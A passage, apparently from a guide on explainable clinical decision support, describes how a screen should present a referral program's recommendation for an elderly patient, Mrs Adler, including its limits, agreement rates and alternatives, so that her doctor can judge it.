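| With six medicines, or an admission risk of 30% or less, the program would not suggest the clinic. | He knows which facts to check |
| The points reflect past referrals, not whether patients benefited. | He won't mistake the score for evidence of benefit |
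| The clinic may prevent an admission for 2 or 3 in 100 patients like her within a year. Few people in the trials had dementia. | He can weigh the likely benefit against the effort of going |
| Geriatricians agreed with the program for 22 of 40 patients over 80 with dementia, and for 80% of all patients. | The program is much less reliable for patients like her |
| Not considered: kidney function, breathlessness, her wishes. | He knows what he still has to find out |
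| Other options: nurse visits at home, a medication review, no referral. | He doesn't have to accept or reject a single suggestion |

The doctor could read all this in under a minute. If that is too long, the first view could show just the facts to confirm, the recommendation, the calculation and the list of what the program didn't consider. He can check most of these against the record or by asking Mrs Adler. The evidence and the agreement figures could be one tap away. Some doctors would never open them, so a short warning such as "less reliable for this patient group" should stay on the first view.

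Suppose the clinician corrects Mrs Adler's medication list to six medicines and the clinic recommendation disappears. Her heart failure has not improved. The screen should keep showing the calculation and the other options, or he might take the missing recommendation as advice against the clinic. He could then ask whether she would prefer a nurse to visit her at home.

If the program were a black box, the third row could contain only an approximation, and the screen would have to label it as one. The developer could still fill in the fourth row by changing the inputs and running the program again.

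The hospital should regularly update the figure of 22 out of 40 by having geriatricians review a sample of cases without seeing what the program recommended. It shouldn't update the figure by counting how often doctors accept the advice, because over-reliance would then make the program look more accurate than it is.
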